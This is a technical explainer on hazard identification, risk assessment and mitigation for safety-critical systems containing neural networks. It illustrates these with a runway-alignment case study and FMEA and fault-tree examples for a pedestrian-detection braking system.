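# Identifying, assessing and mitigating risk in safety-critical systems that use AI

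## The three steps and what a learned component changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, ventilators and the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. The engineers who build these systems look for what could go wrong (risk identification), judge how bad and how likely each possibility is (risk assessment), and then change the design, or the way people operate the system, until the remaining risk is tolerable (risk mitigation).

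The routine has a good record. The fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But the routine was developed for hardware and software specified in advance. Many safety-critical systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network. An AI-enabled system is the whole system containing that component, including sensors, actuators, ordinary software and people. The three steps still apply to AI-enabled systems, but several of their assumptions fail.

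### The vocabulary

If the switch that should cut an electric kettle's power at boiling point sticks, the kettle has a fault, meaning that one of its elements operates in an unwanted way. The kettle then no longer turns itself off, and this loss of a required function is a failure. A kettle boiling dry on a worktop is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. Harm is the actual injury or damage, here a burn or a kitchen fire. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely an event is, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Risk combines severity and probability.

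Most of these definitions come from *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper that the US Department of Transportation produced with NASA. The paper uses "failure" without defining it; engineers usually mean that an item no longer does what its users require. Engineers use these terms loosely, and some call hazards faults, defects or errors.

Suppose a car's emergency braking relies on a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. At dusk, a woman in a long dark coat steps out between two parked vans, and the network fails to detect her. The hazard is that the car is approaching a person and the system has not commanded it to brake. The harm is the collision. Severity depends mostly on speed. Probability depends on how often people step out like this, how often the network misses them, and how often the driver brakes in time.

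Unlike the sticking switch, the car example involves no broken part. The camera and wiring work, and the software runs as built. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in performance that causes a hazard even though nothing has broken. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and a separate standard covers breakdowns.

The hazard is also a property of the car, not the network. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine-learned software, points out that a model cannot be unsafe by itself. Danger arises when software moves something in the world or when a person acts on its output, such as a physician who follows a bad recommendation for radiation treatment.

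In its simplest form the calculation of risk is a multiplication:

R = P × S

where R is risk, P probability and S severity. A hazard with probability 0.01 and severity 1 has a risk of 0.01. So does a hazard with probability 0.0001 and severity 100, so a fairly common nuisance and a rare disaster can come out level. Industries use different scales, and some use a different formula. They also differ on whose probability goes into it. Yu and colleagues take the probability that the hazard arises. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, takes the probability of the harm. Kettles boil dry far more often than they burn anyone, so an assessor has to state which number is meant.

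No system has zero risk. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, and engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out that level together, as a social judgement. The level varies with the setting. The National Academies point out that it differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted risks no airline passenger would accept today. The risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk, and it has to be compared with the tolerable level.

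### Identification, assessment and mitigation

Yu and colleagues have the team prepare for identification by establishing where the AI is (in a vehicle, or in infrastructure such as traffic signals), which task it performs, and how people and the machine divide control. The division of control affects which hazards arise. A human driver can get tired or distracted. A fully automated vehicle removes that problem, but it also removes the person who might improvise when something unexpected happens. Shared control adds hazards at the handover, for example when the car returns control to a driver who is asleep.

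The team then lists hazards, usually by one of several systematic methods of hazard analysis. Whichever method they use, the output is a table that gives each hazard with its causes and possible harms. For object detection in a vehicle, the white paper's sample entries are swerving or braking for objects that do not exist and hitting objects the system did not detect. The possible harms are a crash or an interruption of service. For AI in traffic control, one hazard is failing to recognise vehicles, which could cause the signals to direct a car into space another car already occupies.

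Assessment assigns a severity, a probability and a risk to each row of this table. Engineers need the individual risks to decide which hazards to tackle first, and the total to check whether the system stays within what the requirements allow, because individually modest risks can add up to too much. The first two steps overlap in practice. Yu and colleagues, for example, list causes both as an output of identification and as something that assessment determines.

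Mitigation lowers the probability of harm, its severity, or both. The team can eliminate a hazard, prevent it, avoid the situations in which it arises, monitor for it, or prepare a recovery. Each of these measures can itself fail or introduce a new hazard. For example, adding a backup brake to a car creates the risk that it triggers for no reason on a motorway. The three steps therefore form a loop, because the team has to repeat identification and assessment on the changed design.

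The loop also runs twice over, once on the design and again on the working system:

| Step | Takes in | Produces | At design time | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Context, task of the AI, division of control | Table of hazards, causes and possible harms | Search of requirements, design data and the implemented system | Search for hazards that nobody found during design, using operational data and the deployed system |
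| Assessment | The hazard table | Severity, probability and risk of each hazard; a check on the system's total risk | Design documents, test data, analytic models, past experience | Events and data that nobody predicted at design time |
| Mitigation | Ranked hazards and the system's safety requirements | Changes to design or operation; a residual risk | Safety features, redundancy, removal of failure mechanisms, new requirements | Emergency modes, taking the system offline, avoiding hazardous missions, maintenance |

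How much work this takes depends on the AI's role, and Yu and colleagues distinguish three. In a supporting role, the AI does something unrelated to the vehicle's mission, such as recommending music. In a functional role, it helps with the mission but not with safety, as when it predicts traffic for the navigation system. In a safety-critical role, the mission's safety depends directly on the AI, as when it detects obstacles, recognises lanes, or predicts the wear of a part that must not fail.

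The component's role determines how well it has to perform and how strictly engineers must treat its risks. An occasional poor music recommendation does almost no harm, so simple measures are enough. A single error by an obstacle detector at the wrong moment can kill someone, so its team needs demanding requirements and evidence that the mitigations work. Components in lower roles can still create hazards, such as a recommendation screen that distracts the driver or a bad route that leaves a vehicle stranded somewhere dangerous. Assigning a component to a role does not show that it is safe.

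It is also easy to misclassify a component. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes a sensor network that uses AI to recognise patterns. The AI is not part of the safety function, but its errors matter if a separate safety component uses the network's output. ISO/IEC have a finer scale that covers such cases. At level A the AI is inside the safety-relevant system, and at level B engineers use it only during development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a protective system has to act. Level D is the only level at which separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function at all. Engineers should therefore trace where a component's output is used before deciding its role.

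### Where the process comes from

The three steps predate AI. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) dates most of the rigorous approaches to the years after the Second World War, when the nuclear, aviation, chemical and missile industries each faced public worry or growing dangers and developed very different methods in parallel. In the American military, analysts at first worked after the fact, as McAllister and Turner recount in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. A 1962 document for ballistic missiles was an early step away from this practice, and the general military standard MIL-STD-882 followed in July 1969. The 1977 revision added hazard probabilities and formal risk acceptance. The overview *System Safety* lists the current version's eight elements, which include identifying hazards, assessing risk, reducing it, accepting the remaining risk on the record and managing it over the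 system's life.

This tradition, system safety, covers losses of every kind across a whole system. Functional safety is narrower and covers the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as a valve that shuts when pressure rises too far. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which several industries have adapted, including road vehicles with ISO 26262. Before programmable electronics, functional safety dealt mainly with random hardware failures, because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and according to ISO/IEC, attention moved to systematic failures as software took over safety functions. These failures have a definite cause in the design or the process, and only a change to the design or process removes them.

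AI fits neither category well, and the standard is only now being revised to address it. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. The draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into classes. It includes class I, includes class II only with extra requirements from a companion document, and does not list class III.

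The National Academies describe a functional-safety assessment as eight steps. The first three are hazard analysis, risk assessment and mitigation development, which correspond to identifying, assessing and mitigating risk. Engineers then turn the mitigations into written safety requirements, build the system to meet them, and verify that it was built as specified and validate that it suits its purpose. The last two steps are maintenance and monitoring, then certification and documentation. Much of the overall process therefore consists of checking the system against written requirements.

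### What changes with a learned component

For a learned component, the National Academies write, the specification is a set of training examples. Nobody knows how to write a precise rule for when an array of pixels contains a car. But the examples are always incomplete, since no team can collect every possible combination of camera image and scan from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Where examples are missing, safety depends on smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an output between their labels. Smoothness can fail badly. In one well-known demonstration, a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice changed the output of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, from "school bus" to "ostrich". With a learned component, engineers can therefore no longer assume that they can state the correct behaviour in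 full beforehand and then test for it.

Classical practice also assumes that a component does its job unless something breaks or somebody made a mistake. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology, safety arguments traditionally depend on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe. A learned component, however, makes errors in normal operation. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on the training data, but it rarely eliminates them and guarantees nothing about new data. The National Academies compare an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion, which is 30 million times lower than the 3 percent error rate on ImageNet.

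That comparison is rough because the ImageNet figure comes from a 2019 network, and because mislabeling one photograph differs from a dangerous failure of a car, which takes many images of the same pedestrian as it approaches. Even so, a better camera network alone will not close a gap of that size. The National Academies conclude that engineers must reach the required rate for the whole system, using parts that individually fall short of it. Engineers might add radar, or have the car slow down when the network's output is uncertain.

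Under the aviation software standard DO-178, engineers regard the failure rate of conventional software as impossible to quantify, because its failures come from design errors and not from wear or chance. Yu and colleagues reason that a learned component, because it performs statistically, does have a failure probability that one could try to estimate. This is a small advantage, because many of the hazards come from situations absent from the training data, where a measured failure rate is least useful.

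An average error rate can also hide failures on rare cases. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs. A network that misses all 20 and finds everyone else scores 99.8 percent. Standard training minimises the average error, so it will give up accuracy on rare cases if that improves accuracy enough on common ones. Safety engineering needs nearly the opposite, because the rare case is often the dangerous one. It also assumes that verified performance holds across all the conditions in which the system operates. The National Academies propose to divide those conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and collect data until the component meets them all. Training can also weight errors by the harm they would cause. Both remedies depend on someone having put the rare cases in the catalogue.

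The network in the wheelchair example misses a larger share of pedestrians if the car moves to a place with more wheelchair users. Outside a hospital where one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, it misses 10 percent of pedestrians, even though its parameters haven't changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. One source is a change in the mix of cases, as when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it where the patients are veterans or live in rural areas. Another is gaps in the training data. A network trained on clean stop signs, for example, may do poorly on signs in bad weather. A third is simulated data, which developers need for situations too dangerous to stage, but which differ from real data.

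After distribution shift, evidence gathered before release may no longer describe how the system behaves. The traditional protection is to keep the system inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers meant it to operate, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. But a self-driving car may need a camera and another neural network to detect fog, and that network can make the same kind of errors as the component it is meant to protect.

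The car will meet some things that have no counterpart in the training data. A new type of vehicle, for example, can appear on an ordinary road on a clear day, well inside the design domain. The National Academies call such settings open worlds. Hazard identification assumes that a careful team can list the hazards before the system enters service, and in an open world that assumption fails. Yu and colleagues concede that there is currently no way to be confident that the list is complete. Such confidence was never quite possible for conventional systems either, but a simple one, such as a kettle, has far fewer hazards to list.

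The system needs a way to detect novelty, respond cautiously, and pass the case to people who gather new data and retrain the component. Detection is the weak point because a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, the network's internal representation of it may be much like that of a familiar object. Engineers can test a novelty detector on held-out examples, but they cannot check before release whether those examples resemble the novelties the system will encounter.

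Lastly, conventional development traces each safety requirement to a part of the design and then to particular lines of code, so a reviewer can check what any part is for and where the program meets each requirement. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, which training adjusts together to reduce one overall error score. No group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "detect pedestrians at dusk". As of the end of 2024, the National Academies judged it impossible to find gaps and errors in such a model by inspecting its internals.

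So a reviewer can't trace each part of a learned component to a requirement, and loses one way of catching components that give the right answer for the wrong reason. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It would pass any test in which the bears stand in snow. Testers can look for such shortcuts without inspecting the network's internals, for example by swapping the backgrounds and checking whether the answers change, but they have to suspect the background first. Repair is also harder. A programmer could correct a faulty line of ordinary code, but here the team has to add examples of bears on grass and retrain the network. Retraining can change its answers on other images, so the testers have to retest cases that had already passed.

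## The three steps applied to a neural network for runway alignment

In July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a worked example of the process, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists ways a learned component that helps steer an aircraft after touchdown could fail, rates the consequences and sets requirements to guard against them. Paul, Prince and their colleagues work for GE companies. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy.

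The runway-alignment system is hypothetical, although its neural network and training images exist. Paul and colleagues picked it from four candidates, which they scored using weights of 9 each for publishability and for having an existing AI implementation, and 1 for how safety-critical the use was. They wanted a demanding test of a method for arguing that a system is safe, and were not preparing this network for a real aircraft.

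### The design

An aircraft may one day have to land itself because its pilots are incapacitated, as the pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522 were in 2005. After touchdown, it would have to bring its nose into line with the runway while slowing to a stop.

The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera shrinks and simplifies its images and passes them to its own perception unit. Each unit contains an input filter, which blocks images unlike the training data, and a neural network, which turns each remaining image into two numbers. The first is the crosstrack position *d*, the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centre line. The second is the heading angle *θ*, the angle between the aircraft's long axis and that line. The flight management system, a computer that guides the aircraft along its path, receives all three pairs, calculates a correction and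 sends commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues leave open how the flight management system converts the numbers into steering. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use a simple rule for a similar controller:

φ = −0.74*d* − 0.44*θ*

where φ is the steering angle. If the aircraft is 2 metres right of the centre line and points 5 degrees further right, the rule gives about −3.7 degrees, a turn to the left. An error in either number goes straight into the steering.

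There are two versions of the system. In one, a person can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody can.

### The images and the network

The images come from the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), a public collection recorded in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A simulated Cessna 208B moves along one runway at Grant County International Airport while a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. The recordings cover morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions.

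The network receives a much reduced version of each picture, produced by a procedure from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels, and divides it into 128 squares. For each square it keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels, which gives an image of 8 by 16 pixels in which bright runway markings still stand out. Finally, it shifts the brightness so that every image has the same average, which helps the network work in different lighting. The small input allows the network to be small too, which makes it easier to verify mathematically.

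The network has 128 inputs, three layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, and two outputs. Its developers trained it on 179,327 images from all four conditions and tested it on 26,396 others. They also trained four networks on one condition each. The loss, a measure of average error that training tries to minimise, came out as follows:

| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
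|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The first row shows a clear case of distribution shift, with the morning network's loss about 45 times higher at night. Training on all four conditions removes most of that increase, and Paul and colleagues chose the network trained this way for their study. Its night loss is still four to six times its loss in the other conditions. More night images might not close the gap, since even the network trained only on night images has a night loss of 21.6.

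### Identification: functional hazard assessment

Paul and colleagues identify hazards with a functional hazard assessment, the usual starting point in civil aviation, following the guidance document ARP 4761. The assessment starts from what the system is supposed to do, so engineers can use it before they choose any components, and a neural network needs no special treatment at this stage.

In each row of a worksheet, the team names a function, which may be one that the system provides to other systems or receives from them. The team then supposes that the function fails, either by stopping (loss) or by producing wrong results without anyone knowing (undetected malfunction). Each such failure is a failure condition, roughly aviation's term for a hazard.

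The next entry is the flight phase, because the same failure can be harmless in one phase and deadly in another. The team considers every phase from standing at the gate to landing, and adds rows for a failure condition if its severity differs between phases. For each row, the team describes the effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers in enough detail to assign a severity with confidence, including whether the crew would get a warning and what they could do about the failure. The remaining columns hold the severity, its justification, the level of rigour it requires, and the planned method of verification.

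The top-level function here is to provide lateral steering, and the relevant phase is landing. Loss means that the aircraft gets no steering, and malfunction means that it gets the wrong steering. Paul and colleagues then ask what could produce these conditions one level down, in the perception units, and below that in the network:

| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
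| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception units | Loss of position and heading data from all three units | The flight management system may find no path to the centre line |
| Perception units | Hazardously misleading data from the three units combined | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
| Neural network | Robustness failure: noise or distortion absent from the training data upsets the output | The network gives a wrong position or heading |
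| Neural network | Out-of-distribution input: the images change over time, for example after a sensor update | The filter blocks the images and the network gives no output |

Julian and colleagues had already produced a robustness failure in a similar network that ordinary test runs had not exposed. In 400 ordinary simulated runs of their controller, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. They then searched for the most likely sequence of small image disturbances that would push it off the taxiway. When they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.028, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they found a sequence that succeeded in 26 steps. The disturbances darkened the taxiway's edge lines, and the network was easiest to mislead where the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between the painted dashes.

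Paul and colleagues defined a failure as any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a failure condition at a higher level of the system. They needed a definition because the network is expected to be wrong sometimes. Theirs includes functional insufficiencies, such as a wrong answer on an unfamiliar but normal image.

### Assessment: why the rating is catastrophic

The FAA scale that Paul and colleagues use has five grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A condition is catastrophic if engineers expect it to kill several occupants, or to kill or incapacitate a crew member, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Paul and colleagues give this grade to all four conditions at the system and perception levels because each may leave the aircraft unable to land safely. For example, if the three units together report that the aircraft is left of the centre line when it is actually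 to the right, the flight management system steers it further right, towards the runway edge. The two network conditions get the same grade because each can contribute to a condition at a higher level.

A catastrophic rating requires design assurance level A, the most rigorous grade of development and checking. Paul and colleagues had also assumed level A from the outset, to test their method on a demanding case. The rating is the same whether or not a human supervises the system.

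The assessment assigns a severity, S in the formula R = P × S, to every failure condition. The severity determines how rare the condition has to be, but nobody estimates P, how often the network would cause it. Among their open questions, Paul and colleagues ask how engineers could quote a failure probability for an AI model and write requirements around it, as they can for a conventional sensor.

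### Mitigation: from failure conditions to requirements

Two of the study's four requirements describe the basic task. One requires the perception unit to compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing, and the other requires the network to compute that angle when it receives a filtered image. The remaining two cover failure conditions.

The first of these addresses the robustness failure by requiring developers to augment the training data, usually with altered copies of images, until the data cover all known variations in the input that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Deliberate attacks are outside its scope. Paul and colleagues place the requirement on the data rather than the code because the training examples serve as the network's specification.

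The input filter is meant to block images unlike those in the training data, such as those a recalibrated camera might produce, before the network turns them into plausible but wrong numbers. When the filter blocks an image, the perception unit gives no output.

Neither measure helps when an image looks normal but the network's output is still wrong. The perception unit has no information beyond its training that it could use to detect the mistake. Paul and colleagues therefore use three units and require the downstream flight management system to announce a failure when the data from all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

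### The argument: intent, correctness and innocuity

A list of requirements does not by itself justify approving the system, so Paul and colleagues turn to the Overarching Properties, three properties meant to be sufficient for approving a product for use on an aircraft. The properties grew out of an FAA workshop in December 2015, and *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) is their defining text. They are an alternative to existing standards such as DO-178C, which companies could continue to use.

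Intent means that the written requirements correctly and completely capture what the stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and regulations demand. Correctness means that the product meets those requirements under all foreseeable operating conditions, including abnormal ones. Innocuity means that if the product contains anything the requirements do not call for, it does not undermine the safety assessment. Suppose the stakeholders need steering at night. The system lacks intent if the requirements cover only daytime, and it lacks correctness if they cover night but the network gets night images wrong. Leftover code from an earlier product that could interrupt the steering would violate innocuity.

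Paul and colleagues turn each property into a claim with premises that engineers must support with evidence. For intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions. For correctness, engineers must verify the finished component with a second data set that is logically independent of the training data. Developers who know the second set could tune the network to it, and the test would then show little about how the network performs on other images.

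Innocuity is the difficult one, because engineers cannot trace the parts of a network to requirements, so they cannot identify the parts that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue from the failure conditions instead. If engineers have identified every failure condition of the component, and a requirement on the component or on something downstream mitigates each one, then no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. The reasoning is valid, but it makes innocuity depend entirely on whether the list of failure conditions is complete.

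The properties offer little help with that. They require a safety assessment of the whole product, but Holloway explicitly assumes that doing this assessment lies outside them. Holloway also concedes that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. In 2019, the evidence that they were sufficient was mainly that sceptics had failed to produce a counterexample.

*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, reports an earlier case in which applying the properties exposed gaps. Engineers used them to assess a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. They established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data did not represent real use well enough. The runway study does not reach such a verdict, because it sets out the premises and leaves the evidence for later.

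### Weaknesses that the authors acknowledge

Paul and colleagues call their list of failure conditions "not exhaustive" and explain that a full list was outside the project's scope. More effort would fix that, but they admit a more serious problem in a footnote. For non-deterministic systems in real environments, it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified all possible failure conditions. The innocuity argument depends on their having done so. At present, it can therefore support a judgement that the team searched carefully, but not a proof that no harmful behaviour remains.

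The paper also acknowledges the limits of its mitigations. It describes the training-data requirement as notional and does not analyse its quality. It presents redundancy as a simple example and says there are several other ways to catch a wrong output. It leaves open how to define an abnormal input when the inputs are as complex as images, so the input filter has no specification beyond its purpose. It also leaves open how to test whether a dataset is representative and how to detect a network's failures while it is running.

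Their report also includes the poor night result. They describe it as an order of magnitude worse than the rest, although by their figures it is four to six times worse. They do not use it in the hazard assessment. None of the four requirements mentions night, sets a limit on night error or restricts the system to daylight.

### Weaknesses inferred from the design

Paul and colleagues do not raise the problems below, which emerge from comparing their requirements with the data and the architecture.

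The requirements cover the angle but not the sideways position, although the network computes both. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centre line and 9 metres to one side of it has a heading angle of zero, so a unit that reports zero satisfies the requirement. The requirements also give no tolerance, so a tester cannot decide whether an answer that is 3 degrees off passes. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing set a measurable target for a similar network, which was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centre line at all times.

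The loss figures cannot fill this gap because they are not failure probabilities. The loss adds the average squared error in position, in metres, to the average squared error in heading, in degrees. The night figure of 15.7 could come from typical position errors of about 4 metres with perfect headings, typical heading errors of about 4 degrees with perfect positions, or some mixture. A few very large errors among thousands of tiny ones could also produce the same average. To get a probability, testers would have to define a failure and count failures, and 26,396 test images could still support only a limited claim.

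Error on single images is also a poor guide to whether the aircraft stays on the runway. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used a related network on the same simulated runway and calculated which starting positions would lead the aircraft to end up more than 10 metres from the centre line. Night was worse from some positions and better from others. In one morning run, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off. At night the marking was too dim to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely. The high night loss is therefore a good reason to investigate night landings, but it does not establish how much more dangerous they are. A more useful figure would be the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches an error state, which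 *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) aims to calculate for an experimental Boeing system.

Every training image comes from the right wing, but the design also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. When the aircraft is centred, the runway's centre line lies to the left of a forward-facing camera on the right wing and to the right of one on the left wing. A network trained only on right-wing images could therefore estimate a large sideways error from the left-wing view even when the aircraft is centred. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the camera's position affected even the right-wing network, which tracked the centre line better from the left side of the runway, where the camera had a clearer view of it. Julian and colleagues left adding a left-wing camera to future work. The developers would need new images for the nose and left-wing units, which the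 published test results do not cover.

The images also come from a dataset built for taxiing, not landing. Julian and colleagues had the simulated aircraft move at 5 metres per second, far below landing speed. At a higher speed the aircraft travels further between images, so each wrong output has more effect before the next one can correct it. The requirements cover the approach too, when the aircraft is still in the air and the runway looks quite different.

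The disagreement alarm has the most serious gap. It sounds only if all three units disagree, so it stays silent if two or all three make the same mistake. A flight management system that follows the majority would then follow the error, even if the third unit is right. Such a common-mode failure is plausible here because all three cameras view the same dark runway at night, and networks trained on the same data are likely to fail in the same situations. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) gives some reason for concern, because a check that used an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, failed to predict accurately when the aircraft would get into trouble. Three separate camera views should provide more independence than an ensemble given one image, but Paul and colleagues do not measure how much.

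When the three units disagree, the alarm must not sound until 10 cycles have passed. The requirement does not specify the length of a cycle. At one cycle per second, the rate of the training images, an aircraft at taxi speed would roll 50 metres before the alarm sounded. Just after touchdown, it would roll several times as far.

A hazard remains even if the alarm is prompt, because both the alarm and the input filter turn misleading data into missing data, and the hazard assessment also rates the loss of data from all three units as catastrophic. In the version with a human supervisor, the pilot might take over, unless incapacitated. In the version without one, the flight management system is only required to announce a failure. The design needs a fallback, such as another way to steer or a controlled emergency stop, and the team would have to assess its hazards too.

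## Finding hazards by failure mode and deviation

The safety argument in the runway study holds only if its list of failure conditions is complete. The study drew up that list using functional hazard assessment, which starts from what the whole system should do. Safety engineers have four other established methods, which differ mainly in where they start. In failure mode and effects analysis, they begin with a component failure and work forwards to its consequences. In fault tree analysis, they begin with an unwanted event and work back to its causes. In a hazard and operability study, they look for departures from the intended behaviour. In the situation analysis of automotive hazard analysis and risk assessment, they look for circumstances in which a misbehaving vehicle would hurt someone.

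A camera-based pedestrian detector can serve as the example for all four. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for country roads that they built in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and software calculates the time to collision with each. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A mechanism called the safety cage rejects images unlike the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the cage accepts the image, the car brakes as hard as it can.

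### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949 and Ford later adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes FMEA in seven steps. The analyst lists a component's functions, then the ways each function can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect, the cause and the controls that would detect it, and scores each of the three. The analyst then multiplies the scores to get a priority number and, finally, recommends actions.

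The main function of SMIRK's detector is to report where pedestrians are in time for the car to brake. The failure modes and effects in the table below are illustrative, but the limits come from SMIRK's requirements.

| Failure mode | Effect | SMIRK's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The car does not brake | At most 7 percent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres |
| False detection | The car brakes hard for an animal or a traffic cone | At most 0.1 percent false positives per image within 80 metres |
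| Misplaced detection | The system may judge that the person is out of the car's path | Position correct to within 50 centimetres |
| Late detection | The car brakes late and hits the person at a higher speed | At least 10 images processed per second |

Filling in these rows takes no knowledge of how the network works. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) therefore concludes that the failure analysis the standard already recommends should apply to learned components too. It argues that most software failures are wrong outputs for a given input, whether a programmer wrote the software or training produced it.

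The cause column is harder to fill in for a neural network. A camera's lens, sensor and cable break in familiar ways, and *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies FMEA to failures of vehicle cameras. The neurons and connections in a neural network don't wear out, and none has a separate job that it could fail to do. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that key functions are spread so widely through a large model that "the boundaries are not there anymore".

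*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects FMEA for learned components on related grounds. The technique suits hardware, where engineers know what each part should do and how often it fails. Software failures are systematic, and treating them as random does not expose the underlying design problem. This is a sound objection to using FMEA to explain or count a network's errors, but it does not affect the table above, which only traces what happens after an error.

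Even the effects are less fixed than the table suggests, because they depend on the distance and duration of the error. According to *The missing link* (2021), failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a car that misses an obstacle in one image can compensate by braking harder afterwards, but not if the obstacle stays undetected.

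SMIRK's requirements also limit such sequences by requiring that, in 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, the network misses a pedestrian in at most one image. A network can meet the 7 percent limit and still fail this requirement. If it missed pedestrians in 7 percent of images at random, about 4 percent of runs would contain two or more misses, four times the permitted 1 percent. Real misses are not random, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene.

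An analyst therefore has to specify how far away the pedestrian is, how long the error lasts and what else is happening on the road. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events* reports that it is difficult to find a complete or even representative set of scenes for examining the effects for a driverless vehicle.

### Fault tree analysis

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, the top event, and looks for its direct causes. If any one cause is enough, an OR gate joins them. If they must all occur together, an AND gate joins them. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events whose probability engineers can measure or look up, such as the failure of a relay. The upper part of two trees for SMIRK would look like this:

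| Top event | Gate | Causes one level down |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path | OR | The radar misses the person; the software overestimates the time to collision; the network reports no pedestrian; the safety cage rejects an image of a real pedestrian; the brakes fail |
| The car brakes hard for a traffic cone | AND | The radar tracks the cone on a collision course; the network takes the cone for a pedestrian; the safety cage accepts the image |

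If the causes are independent and have probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the probability of the top event is

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

AND gate: P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

The trees show a problem in the design that does not depend on the network's internals. The safety cage makes braking for cones less likely because it adds a condition under the AND gate. But it also adds a cause under the OR gate, because it may reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual.

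The calculation is less reliable. The network and the cage receive the same image, so a cone that looks like a small child could get past both, and multiplying their probabilities would then understate the risk. A more basic difficulty is that "the network reports no pedestrian" has to be a basic event, because the network has no components to break it down into. An engineer can look up a relay's failure rate in a handbook, but the network's error rate changes with the mix of cases, as in the example of the wheelchair users outside the hospital, so no single number in the tree would be right for every driver.

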